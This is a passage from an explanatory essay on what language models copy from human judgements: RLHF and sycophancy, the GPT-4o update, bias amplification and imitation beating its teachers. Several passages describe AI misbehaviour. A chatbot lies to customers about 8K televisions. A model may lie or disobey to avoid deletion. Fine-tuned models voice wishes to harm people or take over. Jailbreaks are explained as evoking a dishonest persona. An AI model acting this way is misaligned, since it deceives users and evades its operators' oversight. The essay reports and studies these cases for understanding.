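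−r(chosen) + ln Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y))

The sum covers every answer the model could write, so nobody can compute it. Xiao and colleagues replace π_ref in the sum with a distribution that picks each of the two compared answers half the time. Apart from a constant, the loss then becomes minus the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen answer wins, which is the loss used to train the reward model. Fitting a reward model is therefore the same as cloning the chosen answers. The reinforcement learning step trains the chatbot to match the cloned policy. The match is exact when β is 1, which is why the first row of the table shows the raters' own split.

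This proof depends heavily on the half-and-half substitution, but a real chatbot could write millions of other answers about colds that no rater ever compared. The equivalence can also fail in practice. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model and in theory reaches the same optimum. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, DPO made the rejected answers less likely, as intended, but it also made the chosen answers less likely, whereas an imitator would be expected to make them more likely.

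The proof helps explain why training on judgements tends to work better than training on demonstrations. A model that copies demonstrations minimises KL(people‖model), which is large whenever the model gives a low probability to something people wrote, so it has to cover everything in the record, including the weak answers. The reinforcement learning step minimises the divergence in the other direction, which is large when the model writes things that raters seldom chose. The model can therefore drop the weak answers and concentrate on a few good ones. With unlimited data and compute, the two methods should reach the same policy.

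### Recognising a good answer

Another advantage of judgements is that people can often recognise a good answer they could not have written. Lambert illustrates this with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Ines may not write good poems, but she can say which of the two she prefers. A chatbot trained to imitate her own poems would write about as badly as she does, while one trained on her choices could write better poems than hers.

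Xiao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, with their method and asked GPT-4 to compare its output with the answers raters had chosen. GPT-4 chose the model's summaries of Reddit posts 60 per cent of the time and its replies in conversation 65 per cent of the time. However, GPT-4 is a biased judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models used as judges favour longer answers and their own writing.

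The drawback is that optimisation also searches for answers that raters overrate. In best-of-N selection, the simplest kind of optimisation, the chatbot writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the real quality of the answers and the reward model's errors are unrelated and follow bell curves of equal width. The top-scoring answer out of 100 will then be about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical answer, but its score will make it look 3.5 better, so half of the apparent improvement is error. If the errors have a long tail, so that raters would wildly overrate a few terrible answers, a wide enough search will find and return them.

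### Agreement with the user

Raters tend to overrate agreement. A sycophantic answer endorses the user's belief even when it is false, as the amoxicillin answer does. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when training makes such answers more common. Under light optimisation, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters accurately, this happens when the average log-odds of picking the agreeing answer are above zero.

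An average of log-odds can favour a different kind of answer from a count of wins. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of answers. In nine pairs, 60 per cent of raters prefer the agreeing answer, so each pair contributes log-odds of 0.41. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is so dangerous that only 1 per cent prefer it, which contributes −4.60. The average is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction even though agreement won nine of the ten pairs. Strong reactions to a few bad answers can therefore offset a mild general bias in a reward model.

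Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a hint of the user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30 to 40 per cent of questions. On those questions, best-of-N selection made the chatbot more sycophantic as N increased. On the rest, which were the majority, it made the chatbot less sycophantic and its answers more truthful.

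The size of the effect also depends on how often the chatbot agreed with users before training. If raters favour agreement by seven to three and β is 1, a chatbot that agreed half the time will agree 70 per cent of the time after training, but one that agreed 1 per cent of the time will rise only to 2.3 per cent.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, but they have not tested this. They also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of answers that agree with a mistaken user, and calculate the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from growing. To apply the penalty, a developer must detect agreement reliably and know which of the users' beliefs are false.

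*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured how sycophantic replies affect people who discuss their conflicts with a chatbot. Sycophantic replies received quality ratings 0.38 points higher than non-sycophantic ones. People who received them also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, but they were more convinced that they had been in the right (by 1.08 points) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 0.53). A reward model trained on these quality ratings would give higher scores to sycophantic replies, despite their effect on people's willingness to reconcile.

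Raters do not simply reward pleasantness. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found almost no correlation, in the comparisons it analysed, between whether an answer was chosen and its positive tone (0.017) or polite wording (−0.007). These are linear correlations, so they could miss a preference for warmth in some contexts and bluntness in others.

Even a slight preference among raters can grow before any optimisation starts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how strongly features of an answer predict human and reward model choices, and warns that reward models may turn faint patterns in the data into much stronger preferences. Developers can at least look for such patterns in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe an automatic method for finding the features raters respond to without having to guess them first. Across seven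 datasets, a few features that people can understand accounted for most of the predictable part of raters' choices.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each beneficial when considered alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

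Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it sided with the users. The user trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward signal, it relied on whether people liked the answers at the time. Any error in the signal was therefore likely to show up in the trial as a success. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), likewise said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

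Thumbs-up data also fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since the person who clicks the button is nearly always the person who asked the question. Like clicks on social media posts, thumbs-up ratings record a reaction in the moment. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials went well. It did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up signal, so it remains uncertain how much of the change came from that signal.

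### Familiar wording

Raters also seem to like text that sounds familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and argue that it causes trained chatbots to give a narrow range of answers. For example, a chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time.

To test for the bias, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how predictable each answer was to a base model, one trained only to predict text. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* describes the reward as:

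r(y) = true usefulness + α ln π_ref(y)

The estimate of α, the weight on familiarity, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Optimising a model against this reward in effect raises the original probability of each answer to the power 1 + α/β. When answers are equally good, even a small preference for familiar ones can therefore make the model strongly favour the most common answer. If a base model tells three equally good jokes 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, the most common joke rises to 66 per cent when α equals β (a power of 2) and to 92 per cent when α is four times β (a power of 5).

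Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, however. The more predictable answer may also have been clearer, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* points to evidence that deliberately improbable text is often incoherent. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, from 2025, offers a different explanation for the lost variety, which is that the KL penalty makes the model give too much weight to majority opinions. Both causes could operate together. At least some of the variety can be recovered, because *Verbalized Sampling* found that asking for several answers with their probabilities made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

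### What a rater would say and what is true

A reward model that predicted raters perfectly would also predict the judgements they make out of ignorance. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test case in which a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot can see a table of product details that the customer can't. None of the three televisions on offer has 8K, but a chatbot trained on customers' immediate reactions told the customer that two of them did.

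A customer who is pleased by a chatbot's false statement, and cannot tell that it is false, will give the chatbot a high rating. A reward model that correctly predicts this rating will therefore reward the false statement. Training then teaches the chatbot to make that statement even though it had the correct information.

Liang and colleagues compared this chatbot with one trained on hindsight, where the rater was shown the outcome of the purchase before judging the conversation. The rater during training was a language model, Llama-3.1-70B. Then 200 people shopped with one chatbot or the other. In the table, utility is −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price.

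| | Trained on immediate reactions | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both chatbots when most companies would ask for a rating, but customers of the first chatbot would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

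Hindsight works well for televisions because the buyer soon discovers the truth, but it would help much less with the question about antibiotics. Because a cold clears up by itself in a week or so, a user who took amoxicillin may well credit the drug and rate the bad advice even more highly than before. Raters can only correct for what they eventually find out. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that simple outcome simulations may not be enough when the consequences occur over many stages.

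### Human distortions that help training

Copying a human bias can sometimes be useful. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) builds the way people misjudge probabilities into training. According to prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, they give too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to ordinary ones. In the paper's example, a person offered a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of winning $50 and a 20 per cent chance of winning $100 treats these chances as if they were 50 and 30 per cent. An earlier training method, *KTO* (2024), drew on other parts of prospect theory but left out this distortion, on the grounds that people never see a language model's full range of probabilities.

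Liu and colleagues use the distortion to explain why online training works better than offline training. In offline training, a chatbot learns from a fixed collection of answers, often written by other models. In online training, it keeps writing new answers and receiving scores for them, which is slower and more expensive. They argue that fresh answers are closer to what a person would perceive the chatbot as likely to say. They also prove that clipping, a standard technique that limits how much any one token can affect an update, is a special case of sampling with the human distortion.

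The "humanline" method adds both features to offline training with two changes. It regularly updates the reference copy that the chatbot is compared with during training, so the standard moves as the chatbot improves. It also limits the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token, to between 0.22 and 4.48 in most experiments.

In instruction-following tests, online training gave Llama3-8B-Instruct a win rate 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training did, and humanline closed the gap using the offline data. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human* reports win rates against GPT-4 Turbo of just over 15 per cent for ordinary offline training and roughly 25 per cent with humanline. One version of humanline ran more than six times faster than its online equivalent. The article also reports that the Chinese coding model GLM-5 was trained with a combination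 of online and humanline methods.

The evidence that the method works is stronger than the evidence for its psychological explanation. Liu and colleagues took the shape of the distortion from experiments with money, and nobody has measured it for text. Most of the gain came from updating the reference copy, which might help for reasons unrelated to human perception. GPT-4.1 judged the instruction test, so the win rates don't directly measure what people would prefer. The method also did worse on offline answers to which the original model assigned very low probability.

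In a second experiment, on mathematics, a small Qwen model trained with humanline reached the same accuracy as with online training, 59.3 per cent, while collecting new answers 64 times less often. The reward came from checking the format and the final answer, not from raters' opinions, so the human distortion affected how the model learned from its attempts but not whether they were marked correct.

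## Which errors of judgement a copy keeps, loses or adds

Three in ten raters preferred the advice to take amoxicillin for a cold, but the chatbot trained on their choices almost stopped giving it. Plain imitation can remove mistakes in the same way if they differ from person to person, but it will keep a mistake that most people share.

Suppose 101 pharmacists each decide whether a prescription is safe. They are tired and busy, so each is right only 60 per cent of the time, but their errors are independent. The majority will still be right about 98 per cent of the time, because more than half of them are rarely wrong at once. Errors like these, which vary at random between people or occasions, are called noise.

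Systematic error shifts judgements in the same direction each time. If all 101 pharmacists wrongly learned from the same outdated textbook that two drugs are dangerous together, they will all reject the prescription, and consulting another thousand readers of that book won't help. A weaker shared error can be nearly as harmful. If it lowers each pharmacist's chance of being right from 60 to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only 2 per cent of the time.

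A model trained on the pharmacists' decisions will match their frequencies and give the right decision a probability of about 0.6. If it picks at random from these probabilities, it will be right 60 per cent of the time, like the pharmacists. It benefits from the cancelling of their individual errors only if it always picks the likelier decision, which makes it right about as often as their majority decision.

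Developers control this with a setting called temperature, τ. The system raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which has the same effect as a small β in RLHF. A probability of 0.60 stays the same when τ is 1, rises to 0.69 when τ is 0.5, and reaches 0.98 when τ is 0.1.

Whether an error counts as noise depends on whose behaviour the model copies. If Ines always misremembers one dose, a model that copies only Ines will get it wrong every time, while a model that copies 101 pharmacists will probably get it right. Fatigue can cause random or consistent errors. If the tired radiologists that Kleinberg and Mullainathan discuss make random slips, the most common reading will be sound, but if they tend to overlook faint shadows, the model will miss them too.

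Choosing the most common answer also removes disagreement that doesn't come from error. If 60 per cent of patients prefer tablets and 40 per cent prefer injections, a model that always answers "tablets" leaves out the preference of the 40 per cent, who were not mistaken.

### Formulas that beat the judges they copy

Long before language models existed, psychologists found that a copy can judge better than the person it copies. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, 861 psychiatric patients seemed from their personality test scores. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from a weighted sum of 11 test scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Even so, 86 per cent of the formulas agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied did.

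A formula has the advantage of giving the same scores the same rating every time. Its disadvantage is that it loses any skill the psychologist has at reading combinations of scores that a weighted sum can't capture. Goldberg expresses the difference between the formula's accuracy and the judge's, both measured as correlations with the diagnoses, as:

formula − judge = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

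Rₛ measures how well the formula predicts the psychologist's ratings, and Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between the parts of the ratings and the diagnoses that the formulas leave unexplained, so it reflects the psychologist's skill with combinations. The table shows this calculation, using Goldberg's figures, for a typical psychologist and for the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings.

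| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's correlation with diagnoses | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Gained by being consistent | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Lost with skill at combinations | 0.046 | 0.052 |
| Formula's correlation with diagnoses | 0.31 | 0.33 |

A formula fitted to the psychologists' average ratings did slightly worse than the average itself, because averaging had already cancelled much of the noise that a consistent formula would remove. Formulas fitted to individual psychologists did better than the psychologists they copied, but only by a small amount. Goldberg also quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that a formula fitted to judges' ratings will reproduce any misconceptions the judges share about the evidence.

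A formula can predict better than a judge without capturing much of the judge's expertise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares formulas copied from judges with formulas whose weights Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, had drawn at random. They fixed only the direction of each effect. For example, a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. The table gives the average correlation with the correct answer in five studies.

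| What the judges predicted | Judges | Copied formulas | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Teachers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

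The copied formulas beat the judges in every study, but formulas with random weights did about as well overall, and formulas with equal weights did better. Most of the improvement therefore came from applying any sensible formula consistently. According to Dawes, experts are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did.

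Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 per cent of the time and their formulas were right 72 per cent of the time. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some lopsided financial figures and found that 72 per cent of the formulas beat the officers. Simply comparing each firm's assets with its liabilities gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time.

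### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only the moves written as text, without the rules or a view of the board. One model learned from players rated up to 1,000, another from those up to 1,300 and a third from those up to 1,500. The researchers use "transcendence" to mean that a model performs better than every person it copies.

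At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a level of about 1,500. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass the players they imitated, which is what the researchers' theory predicts. If each player contributes equally to the data, a perfect imitator's move probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities. Its expected result is then the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best player's.

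Most of the benefit came from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1,000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and that they blunder in different ways.

The third model did not surpass the players whose games it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like one rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1,500 does not play like one rated 2,000 who makes random errors. In common positions, the moves in the third model's training data were less varied than those in the other two datasets. This supports the explanation, but three datasets are too few to settle it. They also say that removing errors does not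 show that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

Noise doesn't always cancel out in long tasks. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, found that in several sets of human demonstrations for robots, less consistent actions often went with worse performance. Robots usually learn from far fewer examples than chess models do, so the model may not see enough attempts at the same movement to learn which is best. Small errors also build up over a long sequence of movements, as they can in a long text.

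### Misconceptions that most writers share

A correct answer can be the most common one even when most people are wrong. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a small language model, GPT-2, on text that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. Each expert had 20 per cent of the facts right. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly, because the experts' errors were spread over many different wrong answers.

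Real people's wrong answers often agree as well. Abreu and colleagues point out that a model can still do better than its sources if people write more about subjects they understand. Suppose 80 per cent of the public believe a myth about a drug and no pharmacist does. If everyone who writes about the drug either repeats the myth or corrects it, the correction will be the more common answer once pharmacists write more than three eighths of the text. Below that share, a model that outputs the most common answer will repeat the myth every time, so it will be wrong more often than the public.

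In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model learns from human text. Larger models of the time were generally less truthful on these questions than smaller ones, because they were better at predicting what people write. Further training on human ratings can reduce these errors. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before this training, known as RLHF, and much better afterwards. Raters can also pass on a misconception, especially when it flatters the user, but they can reward an answer that is rare in ordinary text.

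### Hurried and deliberate choices

People make different errors when they hurry, so a copy's errors also depend on when and how the behaviour was recorded. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked 981 Americans to choose four films from 42 that strangers had recommended. The researchers labelled the recommendations with randomly assigned names that suggested a particular race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had five minutes and a fast clock that counted milliseconds.

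Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among hurried participants the difference was 3.1 points. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on each set of choices and tested both on the same people. On average, the algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

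Ranking can turn a slight preference into a large one. Suppose an algorithm ranks the 42 films using only the fact that people choose own-group recommendations 19 per cent of the time and other recommendations 18 per cent of the time. If half the films fall in each group, it will put all 21 own-group films at the top, giving them an average advantage of 21 places.

This may explain the results of a second experiment, in which 753 white men showed no clear preference for their own group, whether hurried or not. Algorithms trained on their hurried choices still favoured own-group recommendations by 3.3 places, and those trained on their unhurried choices did so by 1.9. Agan and colleagues argue that averaging over many choices reveals a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. But an algorithm can also magnify a difference that arose by chance, so this experiment is weaker evidence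 than the first that hurry caused the bias.

Agan and colleagues also ran the Facebook audit that found a bias in the main feed but not in friend suggestions. To correct such biases, they propose comparing a quick behaviour with a slower one. Suppose users pause on posts from their own group 7 percentage points more often than on other posts, and comment on them 3 points more often. If tests suggest that automatic bias is three times as strong for pauses as for comments, it accounts for 6 of the 7 points for pauses and 2 of the 3 for comments, leaving a deliberate preference of 1 point in each. The method depends on getting that ratio right. A developer building a model of Ines, whose record is mostly short replies typed between prescriptions, would need a similar way to separate her reflexes from her considered opinions.

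### Preferences read into choices that don't show them

Language models can also add an error by misreading the behaviour they copy. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested this in *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026) with two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They told the models about two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. In the first study, they added that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and gave similar examples with other amounts. These choices suggest that people like Tenits, since they gave up money to get them.

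Each model then chose between a fixed sum and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chance. When the fixed sum was 10, which cost nothing to choose, 37.5 per cent of the simulated participants took it when it was in the currency people liked but not when it was in the other. When the sum was only 5, which halved the expected payment, 17 per cent still did so. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this social proof, the assumption that something is good because other people choose it.

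In the second study, the researchers told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who valued the two currencies equally would make the same choice, because 12 is more than 11. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o's explanations always included the inference that people preferred Tenits. When the researchers swapped the currencies, the models favoured Tanas.

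The models had therefore wrongly treated a choice as a preference without considering the alternatives. However, the prompt also included the words "people tend to treat them differently", which suggested a preference. Without those words, the models might have inferred one less often.

### Loss aversion copied from research on loss aversion

The later studies concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Its usual measure is λ, the weight of a loss relative to a gain. Someone with a λ of 1.5 would need a chance of winning at least $9 to accept an equal chance of losing $6.

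Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o and Qwen descriptions of a made-up experiment in which people could accept or reject coin tosses that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. Some prompts said that most people had rejected slightly favourable bets, and others that most had accepted even a bet with equal gains and losses. GPT-4o's average loss-aversion coefficient (λ) was about 1.24 after reading about cautious people and 1.07 after reading about bold ones. Qwen's averages were 1.74 and about 0.93.

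The models copied people about as much when an experiment had 43 participants as when it had 10,583. A 60 to 40 split among 43 people could easily be due to chance, so a careful reader would give the smaller experiment less weight.

In the last studies, the models read real research papers that describe loss aversion as a bias. Each paper combined the results of earlier experiments, and their estimates of the effect's strength differed. The table gives the λ that two of the papers report for people and the λ of each model after it read the abstract.

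| Abstract in the prompt | λ reported for people | GPT-4o's λ | Qwen's λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09 when it was given no paper to read. Its λ still rose to 1.52 when it read the whole of the first paper instead of the abstract. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on biases may become a self-fulfilling prophecy for language models.

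The studies' instruction to answer "using only the information provided" makes that conclusion less certain, because a model could reasonably take it to mean that it should choose as the people in the paper did. The studies also put the reports in the prompt, so they show how a model uses a text it has just read, not what it learns from millions of texts in training. GPT-4o copied less when it considered all the bets together instead of one at a time. It then copied the reported behaviour only where gains and losses were equal and the bias cost nothing.

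### Newer models

Most tests of newer models have measured their choices without giving them a report of human behaviour to copy. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated loss aversion (λ) for nine models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found values around 1, from 0.88 to 1.59. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that loss aversion fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found little of it in Qwen3 reasoning models. Newer models might still copy loss aversion from a paper, because GPT-4o's λ was also close to 1 until it was given one.

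*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests, but doubts that this reflects better reasoning. Anchoring on irrelevant numbers has been more persistent. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found it in all ten models it tested as search agents. The effect was nearly three times as large in Claude Opus 5 as in Claude Fable 5, and larger still in GPT-5.6 Sol. Reasoning does not reliably remove anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies that found less of it in reasoning models, and a third in which stronger GPT models remained anchored even when told to ignore the number.

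Some models now err in the opposite direction from people. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models released in 2025 or later on six biases. Every model showed anchoring in the same direction as people, but four of the other five biases went in the opposite direction. One of these was framing, in which people judge a treatment more favourably if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive than if they hear that 10 per cent die. These models would pass a test that checks only for the human bias, even though the wording still affects their answers. The study used only five questions per bias, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

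### Biases that are stronger than the data, or absent from it

Reversed biases, like the excessive rationality of digital twins, are hard to explain if models simply mirror what people write. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) reviews further evidence against that view. In one study it cites, models received the same content in African American English and in standard American English. Several models were more likely to give speakers of African American English low-status jobs, or to convict them of a crime. The stereotypes behind these judgements were more negative than any that people openly express today.

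Sampling at a low temperature, like using a small β in RLHF, amplifies any bias found in most of the recorded choices. If employers chose one of two equally good candidates 60 per cent of the time, a model that always gives the most common answer will pick that candidate every time.

Models also have biases that their data probably did not contain. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite evidence that language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people. In another study, models selecting candidates developed preferences between invented social groups, although the groups did not differ in quality. Some biases come from how a model works. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that language models usually process each token using only the tokens before it, so the order of information can affect their output regardless of the training data.

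Cleaner data would therefore remove only some of these errors. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also argue that many biases are getting worse with each generation of models. Their claim is mainly about social biases, and tests of loss aversion suggest the opposite trend. Training may have taught models to avoid well-known errors while leaving less visible ones in place. Lehr owns shares in a company that works on removing bias from models.

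### When a model's output becomes its training data

An amplified bias can grow further if the model's output influences the next round of training. Suppose 60 per cent of human answers to a question lean one way, and a model trained on them answers at a temperature of 0.5. Developers then train a second model on the first one's answers, a third on the second's, and so on. The table shows the share of each model's answers that lean the same way, with and without fresh human answers in the training data.

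| Model | Trained only on the previous model's answers | Half of the training answers from people |
|---|---|---|
| First (trained on people) | 69% | 69% |
| Second | 84% | 77% |
| Third | 96% | 82% |
| Eventually | 100% | 90% |

Keeping half the data human limits the drift, but the models still settle far from the human figure of 60 per cent. The loop makes the models more accurate if the majority was right, but if the majority was prejudiced or misinformed, it nearly eliminates the dissenting answers that could have corrected the majority.

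A model's output often influences the behaviour that later becomes its training data. Agan and colleagues measured part of such a loop on Facebook. Among the ten posts that American users said they most wanted to see, 44.7 per cent came from friends of their own race. The share was 50.5 per cent among the first ten posts in their feeds, and 59.9 per cent among the ten they had most recently reacted to or commented on. The ranking algorithm learns from this last kind of data.

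The figures come from a small group of users at one time, so they do not show that the bias grows from one version of the algorithm to the next. A further laboratory experiment, however, supports the claim that rankings affect what people choose. Participants who chose films from a list ranked by an algorithm trained on hurried choices favoured their own group more than participants who saw a list in random order, because people tend to choose from the top.

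Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe a similar loop in recruitment. In an experiment they cite, people who chose candidates with help from a biased model adopted its racial preferences almost exactly when the bias was moderate, and resisted only when it was extreme. If a company later trains a model on such hiring decisions, the data will contain a preference that appears to be the recruiters' own but came partly from the earlier model. The experimenters did not train a new model on the participants' decisions, so how much the bias would grow in the next round is unknown.

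## Human motives and misconduct learned from text

Ines's colleague Karl gives a patient ten times the right dose, notices an hour later, and emails his manager that the doctor's handwriting was hard to read. The overdose was an error of judgement, and a model that copied the majority of 101 pharmacists would probably avoid it. The email was a lie, but Karl judged correctly that it would improve his chances of keeping his job. Copying the majority prevents lies like this less reliably, because most pharmacists also want to keep their jobs and many might write something similar in his position.

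A model trained on the hospital's email learns to predict Karl's excuse along with the rest. Some researchers fear that models able to predict such behaviour will also produce it when given email accounts and tasks.

### The case against imitating people

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that people are agents, who have goals and act to achieve them. Nearly all training text comes from people, so a model predicts it better if it can work out what the writer wants. Even when the text doesn't state a goal, the model can infer one from the type of person the prompt suggests and write accordingly.

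The text also includes a vast range of personalities, some of them far from benevolent. A prompt might evoke one of these and put that person in the position of an AI whose operators are about to delete it. Many human characters would try to survive, by lying or disobeying if necessary, and a model that continues the text faithfully will do the same. Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody can give strong assurances about such a model, because its operators can't foresee every prompt or every character a prompt might evoke. They add that ordinary human flaws would be more dangerous in a system that knows more than any person and can run as many copies at once.

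Scientist AI is a proposed alternative that would explain what people write instead of continuing it. An imitator that reads Karl's email learns to write similar emails. A Scientist AI would estimate the probabilities that the handwriting was unclear and that Karl was lying. It would pursue no goals, and people could use it to check the actions that other systems propose. The proposal is a research plan, so whether such a system would stay free of goals remains to be tested.

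The argument shows that a model trained on human text can produce a character who schemes. How often a finished chatbot does so depends on how well its developers can choose among the characters the model has learned.

### How one model holds many characters

A language model does not have to average everyone it has read into one person. In effect, it can spread its bets over the characters who might be writing:

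P(reply | context) = Σ P(character | context) × P(reply | character, context)

Suppose 90 per cent of the pharmacists in the training text report their own mistakes and 10 per cent hide them. Those who report mistakes write "let's keep this between us" in 5 per cent of their messages about a mistake, and those who hide them write it in 40 per cent. When the phrase appears in a prompt, the probability that the writer hides mistakes rises from 10 to 47 per cent, and the next message becomes much more likely to contain a lie.

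Further training can shift these probabilities too. Suppose honest pharmacists would admit a mistake 95 per cent of the time and dishonest ones 20 per cent, and developers train the model on three replies that admit one. If training worked exactly like updating on evidence, the dishonest character's probability would fall from 10 to 0.1 per cent, and the suspicious phrase would then raise it only to 0.8 per cent. But two more hints of equal strength would raise it to 35 per cent. This is one way to understand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

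In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend this idea to AI assistants. In their view, a model first learns from text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose responses users read. They think that treating training purely as updating on evidence is somewhat too simple.

Some experiments fit their account. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Writing insecure code suggests a malicious programmer only if nobody asked for it. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controlled the effect also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary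 text. Researchers at Anthropic have found similar patterns of activity, called persona vectors, that control a model's character traits.

### Playing a character and having its motives

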